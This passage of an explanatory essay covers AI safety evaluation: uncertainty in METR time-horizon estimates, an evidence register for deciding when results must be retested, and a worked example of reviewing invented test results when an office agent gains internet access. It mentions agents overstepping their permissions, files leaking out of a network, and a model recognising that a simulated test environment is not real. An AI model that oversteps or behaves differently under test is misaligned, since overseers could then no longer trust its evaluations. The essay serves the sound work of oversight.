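With so little data on long tasks, the estimate depends partly on how the model does on very short ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. A steep curve implies that the model will almost never fail an easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly across the long tasks, where there is little data to correct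 it, so the estimated horizon rises. METR's mistake had a similar effect, because its calculation included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow.

The choice of tasks mattered even more. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few research-engineering tasks accounted for almost all the drop. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is good at tasks of this kind.

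*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate models of obviously different ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, although they show a trend over several years. Overlapping intervals make the models look harder to separate than they are, because the models attempt the same tasks. The criticism still matters for safety, because a release decision concerns one model, and a trend over several years does little to inform it.

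More long tasks would make the estimates more precise. When METR increased its tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to build and to time, and models improve while METR builds the tasks.

Saturation also makes conclusions about one model less reliable when applied to another. Two models that both score 98% on a test look equally capable, although one may be much better at harder tasks. A developer that wants to show its new model is no more capable than the last needs a test on which both still fail a fair number of tasks.

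### A register of evidence

Srivastava and Sah argue that evidence for a decision must be current as well as trustworthy. To track this, Srivastava proposes in R-BED that an organisation keep an Evidence Validity Register, with an entry for each piece of evidence that a decision relies on. Each entry records the claim, the test behind it, the exact configuration tested (including the model, prompts, tools and permissions), a review date and sometimes an expiry date. It also lists the components that the evidence depends on and how heavily it depends on each.

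When a component changes, the organisation looks up what to do:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support an existing permission until a stated deadline, but it can't support new decisions or an expansion of what the system may do. An authorisation can't outlast any evidence it depends on. If the evidence for a claim becomes invalid, the claim returns to "unresolved", and the people who authorised the system must reconsider their decision.

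Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. After a major change to the model, one of its four pieces of evidence becomes invalid, one needs a retest, one needs a review and one is unaffected. Treating each piece separately takes less work than repeating all four, and is safer than continuing to rely on them all.

Srivastava writes that none of R-BED's components has been empirically validated. The values in the table are illustrative defaults, and the register has been implemented only as a demonstration script. Nobody knows how much work it would take to maintain a register for a large system.

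The scheme seems useful for organising decisions, but two parts of it could fail for AI models. First, it relies on the size of a change. A brief fine-tuning run might count as a patch, yet Anthropic's experience suggests that it could substantially alter a model's behaviour. For propensity results, it would be safer to treat any new fine-tuning as at least a minor change. Second, it relies on a list of dependencies. If an entry lists none, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest. If it lists some but omits an important one, the evidence will look valid when it isn't. Small patches can also add up without ever triggering a retest. Srivastava does not model this last problem, but advises organisations to set a limit on accumulated changes.

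### An example: a model gains internet access

Suppose that Model X, the invented model from the specimen entry, works as an office agent on a closed network, and its developer wants to connect it to the internet. The model itself stays the same. The developer goes through its earlier results, all of them invented:

| Earlier result | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 68% on LabFault | Keep | The testers had already given it web search. |
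| Solved 30 of 40 hacking exercises offline | Keep, as a minimum | It can still solve them and may now solve more. |
| Failed all ten longer attacks on a practice network | Withdraw as reassurance | It can now download tools and look up known flaws. |
| Blocked 95% of plainly worded dangerous requests | Rerun | Harmful instructions can now arrive in web pages as well as from users. |
| Passed Overreach | Rerun with new tasks | The old tasks gave it no chance to overstep online. |
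| The Overreach grader caught 91% of oversteps | Rerun on new transcripts | The grader has never seen the agent use websites. |
| Confidential files could not leave the network | Withdraw | The connection creates a route out. |

The developer withdraws two results because the change removes the reason for believing them. It can run new tests of the same claims, but until it does, it should assume that the longer attacks may succeed and that files may leak. It reruns the tests behind three other results because those results may well still hold, though nobody has checked.

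Internet access expands what the agent may do, so under Srivastava's rule the developer should finish the reruns before granting it. The developer could start with read-only access to a short list of approved websites, which would limit the new risks and the number of tests needed. It should also avoid retraining the model at the same time, because if the agent then starts to overstep, it will be hard to tell whether the retraining or the internet access was responsible.

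Rerunning the tests is also difficult. Tests on the real internet can harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and a model may recognise that a simulated internet isn't real. A trial with a few real users could supply some of the missing evidence, as long as the developer monitors the agent closely and can disconnect it quickly.

### When a correction comes after the decision

Corrections often arrive after a developer has acted on the faulty score. Anthropic corrected its system card for Mythos Preview a day after publishing it, removing, among other changes, a quotation that had come from another model. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes). Probably no safety decision depended on this error, but a token budget affects how well a test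 brings out a model's ability. A public list of corrections is good practice, and it would be more useful if each entry also stated whether any conclusion had relied on the error.

A developer needs a record of which decisions used which results, so that it can redo each decision when a figure is corrected. Suppose a developer requires stronger security for any model with a time horizon above 10 hours, and a correction lowers one model's estimate from 11 hours to 8.8. If the interval extends to twice the estimate, the true figure could still be well above 10. Needless security usually does less harm than a missed danger, so the developer should keep the security until it has better evidence. For the same reason, if the correction had instead raised the estimate from 8.8 to 11, the developer should add the security at once.

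The faults in SWE-bench Verified are a reason for a similar review. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable than it is, so a developer that put a model in a lower risk category because of low scores should reconsider that decision. A developer that added safeguards because of high scores has less reason to change them, unless it finds that leaked answers explain the scores.

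When a conclusion is corrected, the developer should also review the assessments of later models that relied on it. If Anthropic found a serious error in its assessment of Mythos Preview, its conclusions about Opus 4.8 would need review too, even if every test of Opus 4.8 had been correct. Other companies, regulators and researchers may have used the same figures, so the developer should publish the old and new scores side by side. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly lists results from the original and expanded versions of its test suite separately.

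If a correction shows that a released model is more dangerous than thought, the developer can tighten filters, limit access or withdraw the model, unless the developer has published the weights. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore look for errors in its tests beforehand, and should not rely on a result whose review date has passed.
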